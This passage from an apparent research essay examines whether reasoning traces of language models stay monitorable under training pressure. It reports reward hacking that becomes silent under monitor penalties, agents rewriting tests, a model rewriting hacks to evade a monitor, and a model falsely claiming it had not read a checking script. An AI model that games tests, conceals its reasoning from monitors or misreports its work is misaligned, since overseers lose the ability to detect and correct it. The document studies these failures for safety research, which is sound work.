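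The contrast appears to have persisted in models after 2025. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, October 2026) quotes a passage about reward hacks from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At the start of a small experimental run, only 11.2% of the hacks were silent. The silent share rose under direct pressure on the trace, but in a comparable run without that pressure, the model's statements about hacking stayed roughly constant. This resembles Baker and colleagues' result more than the quiz result, and it suggests that outcome reward can leave a high rate of disclosure largely unchanged.

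### Before and after large training runs

These experiments used small or artificial runs, apart from OpenAI's observations of one frontier model. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI later asked whether large runs make traces harder to monitor in general. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the paper.

The researchers built 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments. Some insert something into the prompt, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can tell which solution the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats.

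The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 20% of honest solutions scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every solution catches every hack but scores 0, because it clears none of the honest ones.

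OpenAI applied the evaluations at different points in two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability increased in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not materially degrade monitorability, but noted that it had tested only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with hints, an early rise followed by little change. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found early gains in two much smaller open models, with 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Across checkpoints of the same model, scores on science, coding and general questions tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that the model was acquiring a general habit. The size of the early gains may be overstated, because the paper uses the largest improvement over the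 starting model within the first 300 steps, and the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be positive even when nothing has changed.

Three sets of experiments with different models and measures therefore show the early rise. Together they are the best evidence that outcome reward helps make models more open. But OpenAI measured something slightly different from what was measured in the loan and quiz experiments. An average over 24 environments shows whether a model's traces are informative about a fixed set of behaviours, not whether the model states the shortcuts it learned during that run. The average could stay level even if the model never mentioned a new hack. Monitorability also varied widely within the fixed set, and was very low on Scruples, an evaluation that tests whether traces reveal that a model is trying to please the user. Chua and Evans had found a similar gap with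 "Are you sure?".

The same study includes the only controlled test of size among these experiments. OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute ranged over two orders of magnitude, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its traces were easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the result is tentative. It suggests that, if size matters, larger models are harder to monitor at a given level of ability. The loan model's small size is therefore even less likely to explain why it did not write down what it had learned.

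Results from 2026 have made the finding about reinforcement learning less reassuring. In March, OpenAI reported on controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its trace when asked to. A model that cannot control its trace will probably struggle to hide anything in it. In two families of open-weight models, controllability increased with model size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining. On that evidence, reinforcement learning helped preserve monitorability. By November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. Both findings can be true, since the effect may depend on the kind and amount of training, but the March result no longer supports a general rule that reinforcement learning reduces controllability.

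A model may have controllability without using it. The evidence that traces have become less open comes mainly from comparing successive models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported safety researchers' view that GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, which fits OpenAI's system card. But successive models can differ in pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning all at once, so a decline from one model to the next is compatible with OpenAI's finding that monitorability held steady within a run. To find out whether reinforcement learning now contributes to the decline, OpenAI would have to repeat its 2025 comparison on checkpoints from a single run at the current scale.

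## Third argument: whether traces are free of direct pressure

The argument from motive rests on the factual premise that the trace does not affect the score. This was true of the loan experiment and nearly true of R1-Zero, which only had to put its trace between the right markers. It is not true of several models that companies have built for the public, because their developers scored the trace, some on purpose and others by mistake.

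Baker and colleagues point out that developers have ordinary reasons to put direct pressure on the trace. If a company shows traces to users, the traces have to comply with its usage policies, but a model may write out part of a recipe for a dangerous chemical before it decides to refuse. A company may also hope to get rid of bad behaviour by training away bad thoughts, and it has a reason to train for shorter traces because they are cheaper.

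### How developers train the trace

In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used two reward models, which are networks trained to score responses that have no simple check for correctness. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, with the aim of "minimizing interference with the underlying reasoning process". The harmlessness model scored the safety of the whole response, including the trace. So DeepSeek knew the case for leaving the trace alone but made an exception for harmful content, where someone monitoring the model would most want the trace to show its actual reasoning.

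The Chinese company MiniMax went further with its model M1, released in 2025. The company first rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, then gradually mixed in general tasks on which a reward model scored the whole response, including the trace. The reward model gave longer traces higher scores, so M1 learned to write longer ones, and MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model during the run.

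Other pressures affect the form of the trace. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, penalised length so heavily in training Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning is at most a paragraph long.

A developer can also shape traces without rewards, by choosing which ones the model imitates. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses, which the developer usually filters first. DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed traces that showed guesswork, contradicted the final answer or made no sense.

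Published accounts of a model's training often don't settle whether its traces were free of direct pressure. Alibaba finished training Qwen3 with reinforcement learning on 20 kinds of task, including some meant to match human preferences, but didn't specify whether the graders read the traces. The same uncertainty applies to Nvidia's Llama Nemotron. Zhipu AI trained three models, one each for reasoning, chat and agent tasks, and then combined them into GLM-4.5, whose traces could therefore have been under different pressures on different kinds of task.

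### Penalising an agent for announcing that it will cheat

Baker and colleagues tested how direct pressure affects an agent that is already open about cheating. They trained an agent in the same setup where their smaller coding agent had learned to edit the tests and say so, but with one change to the reward. The agent now scored only if it passed the tests without being flagged by a GPT-4o monitor that read only its trace.

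| What the agent does | Reward for passing tests | Reward with the monitor added |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code properly | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats and the trace reveals it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and the trace doesn't reveal it | 1 | 1 |
| Fails the tests | 0 | 0 |

The penalty gives an announced hack the same reward as a failure, but an unannounced hack still gets the same reward as a proper fix. Suppose the agent tries a problem it can't solve honestly eight times and produces three announced hacks, one unannounced hack and four failures. If the reward depends only on the tests, all four hacks get an advantage of +1. With the monitor added, only the unannounced hack counts as a success, and its advantage rises to +2.65.

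The penalised agent solved more problems properly and cheated less than the unpenalised one. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. In a typical trace, the agent considers a few ways to fix the problem and mentions functions it wants to double-check, then rewrites a test so that it passes trivially.

The hack was so simple that the agent probably didn't need to write about it. Baker and colleagues note that the hack escaped detection only because the monitor could not see the agent's actions. They also expect more complex hacks to be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, at least for now. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that direct pressure can remove statements a model tends to make, but weaker evidence that it can remove statements the model needs to make.

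They also tried using the monitor only after training, as a filter. The agent kept producing solutions to a problem until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions under this test than the ordinary agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the penalised agent's accepted solutions began to include many more hacks, while the ordinary agent's rate of accepted hacks stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the ordinary agent cheated so often and so openly that it frequently failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

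A developer who could see that turning point coming could stop training just before it and keep the benefit. Baker and colleagues could see it because they had planted a hack that a program could detect. Without such a check, a developer can't tell from a fall in alarms whether the agent has stopped cheating or stopped mentioning it.

Monitors can put some pressure on traces even when their output isn't part of the reward. During its frontier runs, OpenAI used the monitor's alarms to decide which bugs in the training tasks to fix. Hacks that the model described openly therefore tended to stop working, while any it didn't describe could still be rewarded. Baker and colleagues call this a very small evolutionary pressure and found no evidence of harm from it.

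Anthropic likewise acts on what its monitors find but does not train directly against them. In a test described in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the company gave the model transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught, and asked it to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still triggered enough alarms to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against the monitor. The condition is more realistic for a developer that does, because training also consists of many attempts with feedback.

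### Google's runs with and without visible traces

Baker and colleagues deliberately punished admissions of cheating. In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence from two runs, one with direct pressure on the traces and one for comparison. The first run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
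| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that were silent | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had grown by about a quarter, but anyone tracking it by searching for words such as "hack" would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half.

The figures also suggest where the silent hacks came from. Suppose that the model produced 1,000 hacks in some period at the start, and that the number rose by the same 26%. Openly stated hacks would then have fallen only from 888 to about 801, while silent ones rose from 112 to about 459. On these assumptions, most of the change was an increase in silent hacking, with a much smaller decline in open hacking. The terms fell by far more than the number of open hacks, so the traces that still admitted a hack may have done so in fewer or milder words. (The measures may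 also not count quite the same things.)

This run alone could not show that direct pressure was responsible, because outcome reward might have reduced the statements by itself, for example if the model got better at hacking without writing about it. But in that case, the statements should also have declined in a run whose reward ignored the trace. In a comparable run where Google hid the traces from the reward, hack-related statements stayed roughly constant.

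This supports the part of the argument from motive that had the least evidence, the claim that a model will hide its reasoning only if training gives it an incentive to. When Google removed the incentive, the decline did not occur. The loan experiment could not test this claim because its model was not open about its reasoning to begin with.

The comparison shows only that a model that already mentions its hacks can keep doing so under outcome reward, not that removing direct pressure would make a silent model start mentioning them. It also rests on two small runs that were comparable but not identical. If the model was also hacking more, a steady rate of statements would not rule out an increase in silent hacking.

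Concealment went much further in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the monitor ended up catching almost nothing, than in Google's, where the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks. One likely reason is that Baker and colleagues' monitor looked specifically for intent to cheat. The models may also differ. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control over their traces than OpenAI's, and that as of October 2026 the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more than any current model. A model with more control could presumably adapt to the same pressure faster. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody seems to have known how much control it had, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

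### Pressure on style

These experiments concern pressure on what a trace reveals. Much less is known about pressure on language, length or readability. The simple selection formula suggests that the effect of such pressure depends on whether stating a strategy raises or lowers the style part of the score.

A reward for keeping a trace in one language probably doesn't affect which plans the model writes down. "I'll skip the tests" and "I'll fix the parser" are equally good English, so the reward doesn't favour either. It may even help a monitor, since a trace that switches between languages is harder to read.

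A length penalty is different because it penalizes every sentence, including honest ones, and GRPO can magnify even a small penalty. As of 2025, Baker and colleagues had not found shorter traces to be a problem, but they were tracking the issue. They also warned that a penalty could push reasoning from the text into the model's activations. Rewarding length, as MiniMax did by accident, does not solve this, because a model can pad a trace without adding anything about how it reached its answer.

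Filters are the hardest to classify because a rule about style often removes content too. DeepSeek's rule against blocks of code would discard a trace in which a model drafts a hack before using it. Alibaba's rule against guesswork has a sensible purpose, but a model that learns only from confident traces will still sometimes have to guess, and it will have no examples of admitting it.

Even the rule against traces that contradict the final answer could backfire. When Anthropic's quiz model reasoned towards the correct answer and then switched to the hinted one, the contradiction was a clue that something other than the written reasoning had determined the answer. The filter would remove such traces and keep those in which the model argued smoothly for the wrong answer. This is a guess about the filter's effect on such a model, not a finding about Qwen3.

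### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

A company can also put pressure on traces without meaning to. Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Mythos Preview that a technical error had let reward code read the model's traces in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The code sometimes included preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also occurred with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separately, some fine-tuning examples had passed through filters that could read earlier models' traces.

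Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test of whether the traces are still useful, Anthropic replaced the model's working on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so its performance did not depend on information hidden in the exact wording.

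That result is some evidence against coded messages, but it doesn't show that traces are complete. The loan model's traces left out the deciding fact, yet they would probably also have passed the paraphrase test. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model's trace gives a complete and accurate picture. It claims only that if a topic is absent from the trace, the model is probably not doing long chains of reasoning about it.

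The AI safety group Redwood Research criticized Anthropic over this. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts at least two independent technical errors. The earlier one had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

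Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, for instance by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of all examples contained a trace, the chance that none of those 100 did would be 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. For errors this rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace in a response and checks whether the score changes.

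Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's case for the model's safety relies little on traces, so protecting them was not a top priority. By contrast, Redwood praises OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its traces free of this kind of pressure.

### Accidental exposure at OpenAI

OpenAI then found that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect when training scores the trace, and when it used the system to check past runs, it found that graders had read the traces of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. The mistake matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because monitoring traces is, as Guan and colleagues put it, "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy".

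OpenAI showed its analysis to Redwood before publishing it, and Redwood responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Its evidence was that seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability, measured with the method from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the model's monitorability score was unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

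Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects too narrow for these measurements to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader penalized only those responses. That would be 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while remaining just as open about everything the monitorability tests cover.

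Being rare would not protect such a statement. Under the selection formula, a rare statement that lowers the score becomes less common by roughly the same percentage each round, however rare it is. With the earlier step size of 0.1, a loss of 0.5 points and a grader that reads 1.5% of responses, the reduction is 0.075% a round. The statement would become half as common after about 920 rounds, whether it began in one response in 100 or one in 10,000. This assumes that the model applies what it learns from graded responses to the rest, and that the training samples contain enough of the rare statements for it to learn from them.

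How much pressure it takes in practice is unknown. The graders that saw the trace agreed with those that didn't about as often as two versions of the grader without the trace agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. A comparison like this could miss a change in 1% of the scores. If the run used ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, 1% of the affected responses would be up to 1.5 billion tokens. That is a tiny part of the run, but possibly more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability breaks down.

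OpenAI had also tested this by deliberately grading traces in experiments. All but one of the experiments graded traces on more samples than the released models' training had, and none substantially changed the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the trace sounded. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties, but pointed out that others, such as whether a model ever mentions misaligned goals, might change at a different rate. This is also a reason not to treat the result as showing how much direct pressure is safe in general.

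The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the exposure had taught the models to suppress such mentions. Even if it had, their traces would probably still show an attempt to do something harmful. The main loss would be early evidence that a model had bad goals, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem. The reviewer also noted that the public evidence would not persuade anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

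Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, and that this is largely because Anthropic's training in effect optimises against the trace. He attributes most of that effect to training on the models' outputs, which can change the trace even when no grader reads it. So neither company's accident looks like the main reason some models' traces are less open than others.

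## Third argument: whether absence of direct pressure is enough

Even if a developer keeps every grader from seeing the trace, as the argument from motive requires, the argument's conclusion could still be false. A score that depends only on the output can indirectly penalize open traces. And even when openness doesn't lower the score, the model may not have the habit of writing openly.

Korbak and colleagues raised the first possibility in July 2025. If training makes outputs look good to a preference model, they warned, it may also put some pressure on the trace, because the same weights usually help to generate both. At the end of that month, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, reported the effect in a small model. (They signed with their forum names.)

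### How a penalty on the output reaches the trace

Suppose an agent has learned to read a problem's answer from the script that checks it. It reasons in a trace that no grader sees, then submits the answer with a short message to the user. The developer gives one point for a correct answer and takes off half a point if the agent admits in the message that it read the script.

Write z for the trace, y for the output, T(y) for the task score and P(y) for the penalty. The model writes the trace from the prompt x, then the output from the prompt and the trace together, so the policy gradient splits into a part for each:

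∇J = E[(T(y) − P(y)) × (∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z))]

Multiplying out the brackets gives four effects.

| | Effect on the trace | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | Traces that lead to correct answers become likelier | Correct answers become likelier |
| Output penalty | Traces that lead to penalised outputs become rarer | Penalised outputs become rarer |

The developer wanted the penalty to have only the effect in the bottom right-hand corner. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, uses the policy gradient to identify two routes by which the penalty also changes the trace. The paper calls these routes conditional and parametric feedback spillover.

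Conditional spillover happens because the model writes its message with the trace in view, so a trace that mentions the script (an open trace) makes an admission in the message more likely. Suppose the message admits the cheating 80% of the time after an open trace and 20% of the time after a silent one. Both kinds of response solve the task and earn 1 point, but an admission loses 0.5 points, so responses with open traces average 0.6 points and those with silent traces average 0.9. If we put this gap of −0.3 into the simple selection formula with the earlier step size of 0.1, a model that starts with half of its traces open would have only 5% open after about 100 rounds.

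The decline would stop sooner if the model learned to leave the admission out of its messages whatever the trace contained, because responses would then score the same with or without the admission in the trace. So the model's openness depends partly on whether it learns to separate the message from the trace before it learns to write a different trace.

Parametric spillover can occur without a link between a particular trace and the message after it. The update makes admissions rarer in messages by changing the model's weights, and the model uses the same weights to write its traces. A model that learns not to mention the script in its messages can therefore stop mentioning it in its traces too.

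Both routes require a score that depends on how the output reads. If the output is only "408" and a program checks it, the output contains no admissions to penalize. The objection then doesn't affect the argument's first premise, that a model loses no reward by revealing its reasoning in the trace. For the agent with the message, the premise is false even though its trace is private.

### Experiments with output penalties

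lukemarks and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on a puzzle about which objects switch on a detector. They penalised the word "detector" in the output, and in some runs it disappeared from the trace as well.

That result could be only a matter of vocabulary. In a second task, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros, but the experimenters had altered the target answers so that an honest solution always failed. The model could succeed only by reading the answer from the checking script or tampering with the script. A penalty on the words "ground truth" in the output almost eliminated them from the trace, but the model still read the answer from a variable with that name, and its success rate did not fall.

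The experimenters then replaced the word penalty with a judge model that penalised any talk of reading the script. The trained model talked about it less in both places. In most of its responses, it claimed in the output that it couldn't read the script, even though it read it in the same turn. However, it passed 11 percentage points fewer tasks than without the penalty.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded to lukemarks and colleagues that the cheating was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning, and that with only one task the model could learn tricks specific to it. Shah also asked how many set-ups they had tried before getting the result. They replied that the word penalties had worked the first time, but that the judge had needed several versions of its prompt. They had since run the judge experiment for four times as long. The pass rate reached 87%, above the 82.6%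 average of the shorter runs, and the judge's penalty score for the trace fell to 0.05. This was a single run, but it suggests that the loss of accuracy may not be permanent.

Drori and colleagues repeated the experiment in three settings and averaged ten runs of each condition. They also tested two remedies. To block parametric spillover, they used separate models for the trace and the output, so that updating the model that writes the output could not change the model that writes the trace. They call this "mind and face", after a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo. To block conditional spillover, they used reward targeting, which deletes the bottom left-hand term from the update, so that the trace is trained on the task score but not on the output penalty.

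| Setting | What the output penalty targeted | Effect of the penalty on the trace | Effect with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B submits an answer that it can reliably get only from the checking script | The word "verifier", or talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions, though the answers were nearly always right | No spillover, and reward stayed high |
| Qwen-14B factors the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished | It mostly returned, at the same reward |
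| Qwen3-4B answers questions with random "correct" answers that a hint gives away | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions stayed near their unpenalised rate, but reward fell almost to zero |

The remedies did worst in the last row, which is the setting closest to the quiz experiments. Each remedy on its own preserved mentions of the hint but reduced the reward somewhat. The reward combines the task score with the penalty, so a low total could come from wrong answers, penalised outputs or both.

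The polynomial result should be read differently from the other two. One reader asked how the trace could be hiding anything, since the penalty targeted writing the expanded derivative and the model had stopped doing that. The experimenters conceded the point and now describe this setting as one where an output penalty greatly changed the reasoning in the trace, not as an example of concealment. The result is still a problem for the argument from motive, because a developer who puts no direct pressure on the trace presumably expects output rules not to change it much.

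This is all consistent with the argument from usefulness. Drori and colleagues point out that their models mostly dropped steps they didn't need to write, or named a method they clearly hadn't used. As with direct pressure, the text at risk is what the model doesn't need.

### From small models to released ones

Later experiments partly addressed the caveat about single tasks. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three kinds of multiple-choice question that contained leaked information. They rewarded the models for using the leak and penalised them if a summary after the trace revealed it. They then tested the models on a fourth kind of question and on medical questions where agreeing with the user would be dangerous. The models still tended to give the answer favoured by the extra information, and their traces tended not to mention why, although no grader had ever read a trace. The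 published graphs show the clearest of four runs. Using the leak also took no written reasoning, so Shah's caveat about easy cheating still applies.

How much of this happens in released models is unclear. Their developers train outputs to read well, and Greenblatt guessed that such training explains much of the reticence of Anthropic's models. But a toy experiment penalises one thing the model does in nearly every episode, while a company trains on thousands of tasks, and in most of them the model has nothing to disclose. In OpenAI's two frontier runs from 2025, average monitorability held steady, so any indirect pressure in those runs was too weak or too narrow to lower it.

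Released models' traces may also differ more from their outputs than a briefly trained small model's do. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared traces with reasoning written in the visible output, using six models. The two differed consistently in features such as backtracking and talking to oneself, and for some models one or two of these features were enough to distinguish them with over 90% accuracy. A model with two such distinct styles might apply what it learns about outputs only to its outputs. This is a guess, since a habit of omission could still spread from outputs to traces despite the difference in style.

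The experiments show that output training can suppress what a trace reveals, through mechanisms present in any model that uses the same weights to write its trace and its output. They don't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. A developer could measure it by training two copies of a model, one with reward targeting and one without, and comparing what their traces reveal.

### Habits that the reward leaves alone

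The loan model was under no indirect pressure either, because its output was a single word and a program checked it. It still never gave nationality as a reason. Even if models hide their reasoning only when they have an incentive to, a model without one may omit its reasons because it learned to write that way, just as it learned to write in paragraphs.

An idealised calculation shows how firmly an outcome reward can leave such a habit in place. Suppose training maximises the average score R(y) minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible model then gives each response the probability

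π*(z, y | x) = π₀(z, y | x) × e^(R(y)/β) / C

where C is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score depends only on the output, so all responses with the same output get the same multiplier. Among those responses, the multiplier cancels:

π*(z | x, y) = π₀(z | x, y)

Training changes which answer the model gives, but the mix of traces accompanying each answer stays the same. Before training, the chat model presumably approved the Canadian administrator some of the time, on the grounds that his deficit was small. The ideal trained model approves him nearly every time, on the same grounds. If the chat model never approved anyone for being Canadian, the ideal trained model doesn't either.

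The same calculation shows that selection can raise the share of responses that state the rule only up to a limit. Suppose that 5% of the starting model's responses to a prompt state the rule and are right 80% of the time, while the others are right 40% of the time. Responses that state the rule then make up 0.04 of the total 0.42 that are right, or about 9.5%. After ideal training, almost every response is right and about 9.5% state the rule, which is nearly double the starting rate but the most that selection can achieve.

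Real training doesn't reach this ideal. It works from limited samples, and changing the model's behavior on one prompt affects its behavior on others, which is probably how training on mathematics and coding made Anthropic's model mention quiz hints more often. But some evidence supports the general tendency. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites RL's Razor, the principle that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. It also cites findings that this training often just draws out patterns of reasoning the model already had.

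A model can also inherit a habit of openness. A coding agent that starts out describing its hacks in its trace may keep doing so, as happened in Google's comparison run, where the reward did not depend on the trace. Without direct pressure, a model mostly keeps doing what it did before, so the absence of pressure predicts little unless we also know the model's history.

That history often includes pressure, such as the chat training that may have made the loan model reluctant to cite nationality. The reluctance could also have come from pretraining, since people who write loan assessments give financial reasons, and those who discriminate seldom say so in writing. Keeping graders away from the trace for an entire run would not undo either influence.

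*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a September 2026 post about GPT-6 Astra, points out that the pretraining text for new models may now include many examples of AI companies monitoring reasoning traces. A model could learn from these examples that others will read its reasoning, even before a grader has scored any of it.

### Drift in the wording

A habit can also decay when no reward maintains it. The most important one here is using words in their ordinary senses, because a trace can contain everything that determined the answer and still be useless to a reader who can't understand it.

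Sullivan and Koller tried to prove when this can happen. They define a model's language drift as its average distance from human language, measured by KL divergence:

LD(π) = E[Σ P(z, y | x) × log(P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x))]

P is the probability that a person would write trace z and answer y in response to prompt x. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only require that it exists. They also assume that the vocabulary is finite, that texts have a maximum length, and that people and models give every possible text at least a tiny probability. The reward is 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. A training run is any sequence of models whose average reward never falls.

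Sullivan and Koller prove three results under these assumptions. First, outcome reward puts no upper limit on drift, since a model can change its traces in any way that leaves its answers as good as before. Second, supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because if a model must keep predicting a fixed set of example traces at least as well as it did at the start, the probability of any of those traces can't approach zero. Third, for any cap on drift, some higher cap allows a higher reward. They conclude from the third result that developers can't limit drift without giving up some performance, and suggest that preserving monitorability also requires giving up some performance.

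These results are weaker than they sound because of how drift is defined. This form of KL divergence is large when a model rarely writes something that people would write, but it is rather insensitive to whether the model also writes things that people would not. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most log 2, or about 0.69. Drift can also grow without limit while the trace stays perfectly readable. For example, a model that always solves a problem with the same clear English paragraph can have a far higher drift than the first model, because it no longer uses the other ways people would write the solution.

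The third result has a similar problem. Suppose people who have correctly worked out 17 × 24 still write down the wrong answer 1% of the time, through slips of the pen. A model that writes the same working but slips only once in a million times has a drift of about 0.08. If it slips once in a trillion times, its drift is about 0.22, and the drift grows without limit as the slip rate approaches zero. The reward and the drift rise together, but no one reading the trace would notice any change.

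Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this result can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem too hard for most people, human-like working usually leads to a wrong answer. If the model wrote such working and then answered correctly, the words in the trace would no longer have their normal meaning. This is a fair point about a model that keeps the bad working, but a model could also write correct working that few people would have found. That also counts as drift, though a monitor would have no reason to object to it.

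Their experiments are more informative about legibility. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, once with outcome reward and once by imitating written solutions, using five random seeds each time. To measure legibility, they cut each trace off at ten points and asked three small chat models to guess the answer from the fragment, without seeing the question.

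| Model | Solved before training | After outcome reward | After imitation | Legibility gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

A negative gap means the traces from outcome reward were harder to follow than those from imitation. The first column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer in the response was right, because the untrained models often kept going after the answer and made up new questions. Qwen could already do most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and only their traces became relatively hard to read. In one example, a Llama model confuses the cost of a dog, which isn't given in the problem, with the cost of grooming it.

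This fits the hypothesis that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. That would be bad for monitoring, because newly learned behaviour is the most important kind to be able to read about. But with only three models and one set of problems, other differences between Qwen and the rest could explain the result. The comparison is also with models that had just been trained on written solutions, so it doesn't show that outcome reward made any model less legible than it was originally. And no experiment tested the claimed trade-off between drift and reward.

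In a second test, Llama models trained with outcome reward from different seeds were worse at reading one another's traces than those trained by imitation, and the same was true of Gemma. Each run had apparently developed its own way of writing traces. A developer who hopes to monitor a model with another trained from a different seed therefore can't assume that the monitor will understand what it reads.

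Larger models show more extreme cases. The paper reproduces part of a GPT-5 trace, which the evaluation organisation METR found, that includes the line "Ear illusions." Sullivan and Koller also cite work by Jose, who found that deleting the illegible parts of traces made models considerably less accurate, so the models were apparently using text that people could not read. GPT-6 Astra is a milder case. UK AISI reports in OpenAI's system card that the model's reasoning is compressed and has more phrases of unclear meaning than that of earlier models, though a reader can generally follow it. The institute expects that some of those phrases would make sense with more context, and it has preliminary evidence that legibility declines in the later turns of a long task.

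### Controllability before GPT-6 Astra

Until recently, models had little control over their traces, which could reassure a developer worried about hidden motives. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, measured that control. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by adding instructions about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words, to standard benchmark questions. They then counted how often models followed the instructions. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

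Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised the rate only slightly, and longer reasoning lowered it. The controllability of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. This supported the argument from motive, because it suggested that outcome reward made concealment harder. OpenAI added that it didn't understand why controllability was low or know whether it would stay low.

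In April, METR (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models to follow instructions about their traces. By the first checkpoint, controllability on similar instructions had risen substantially. It also rose on OpenAI's tests, which the models had not trained on, though more for OpenAI's open-weight models than for the Qwen models. So at least part of models' earlier weakness at controlling their traces came from a lack of practice, which a small amount of training could correct.

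### The rise in GPT-6 Astra

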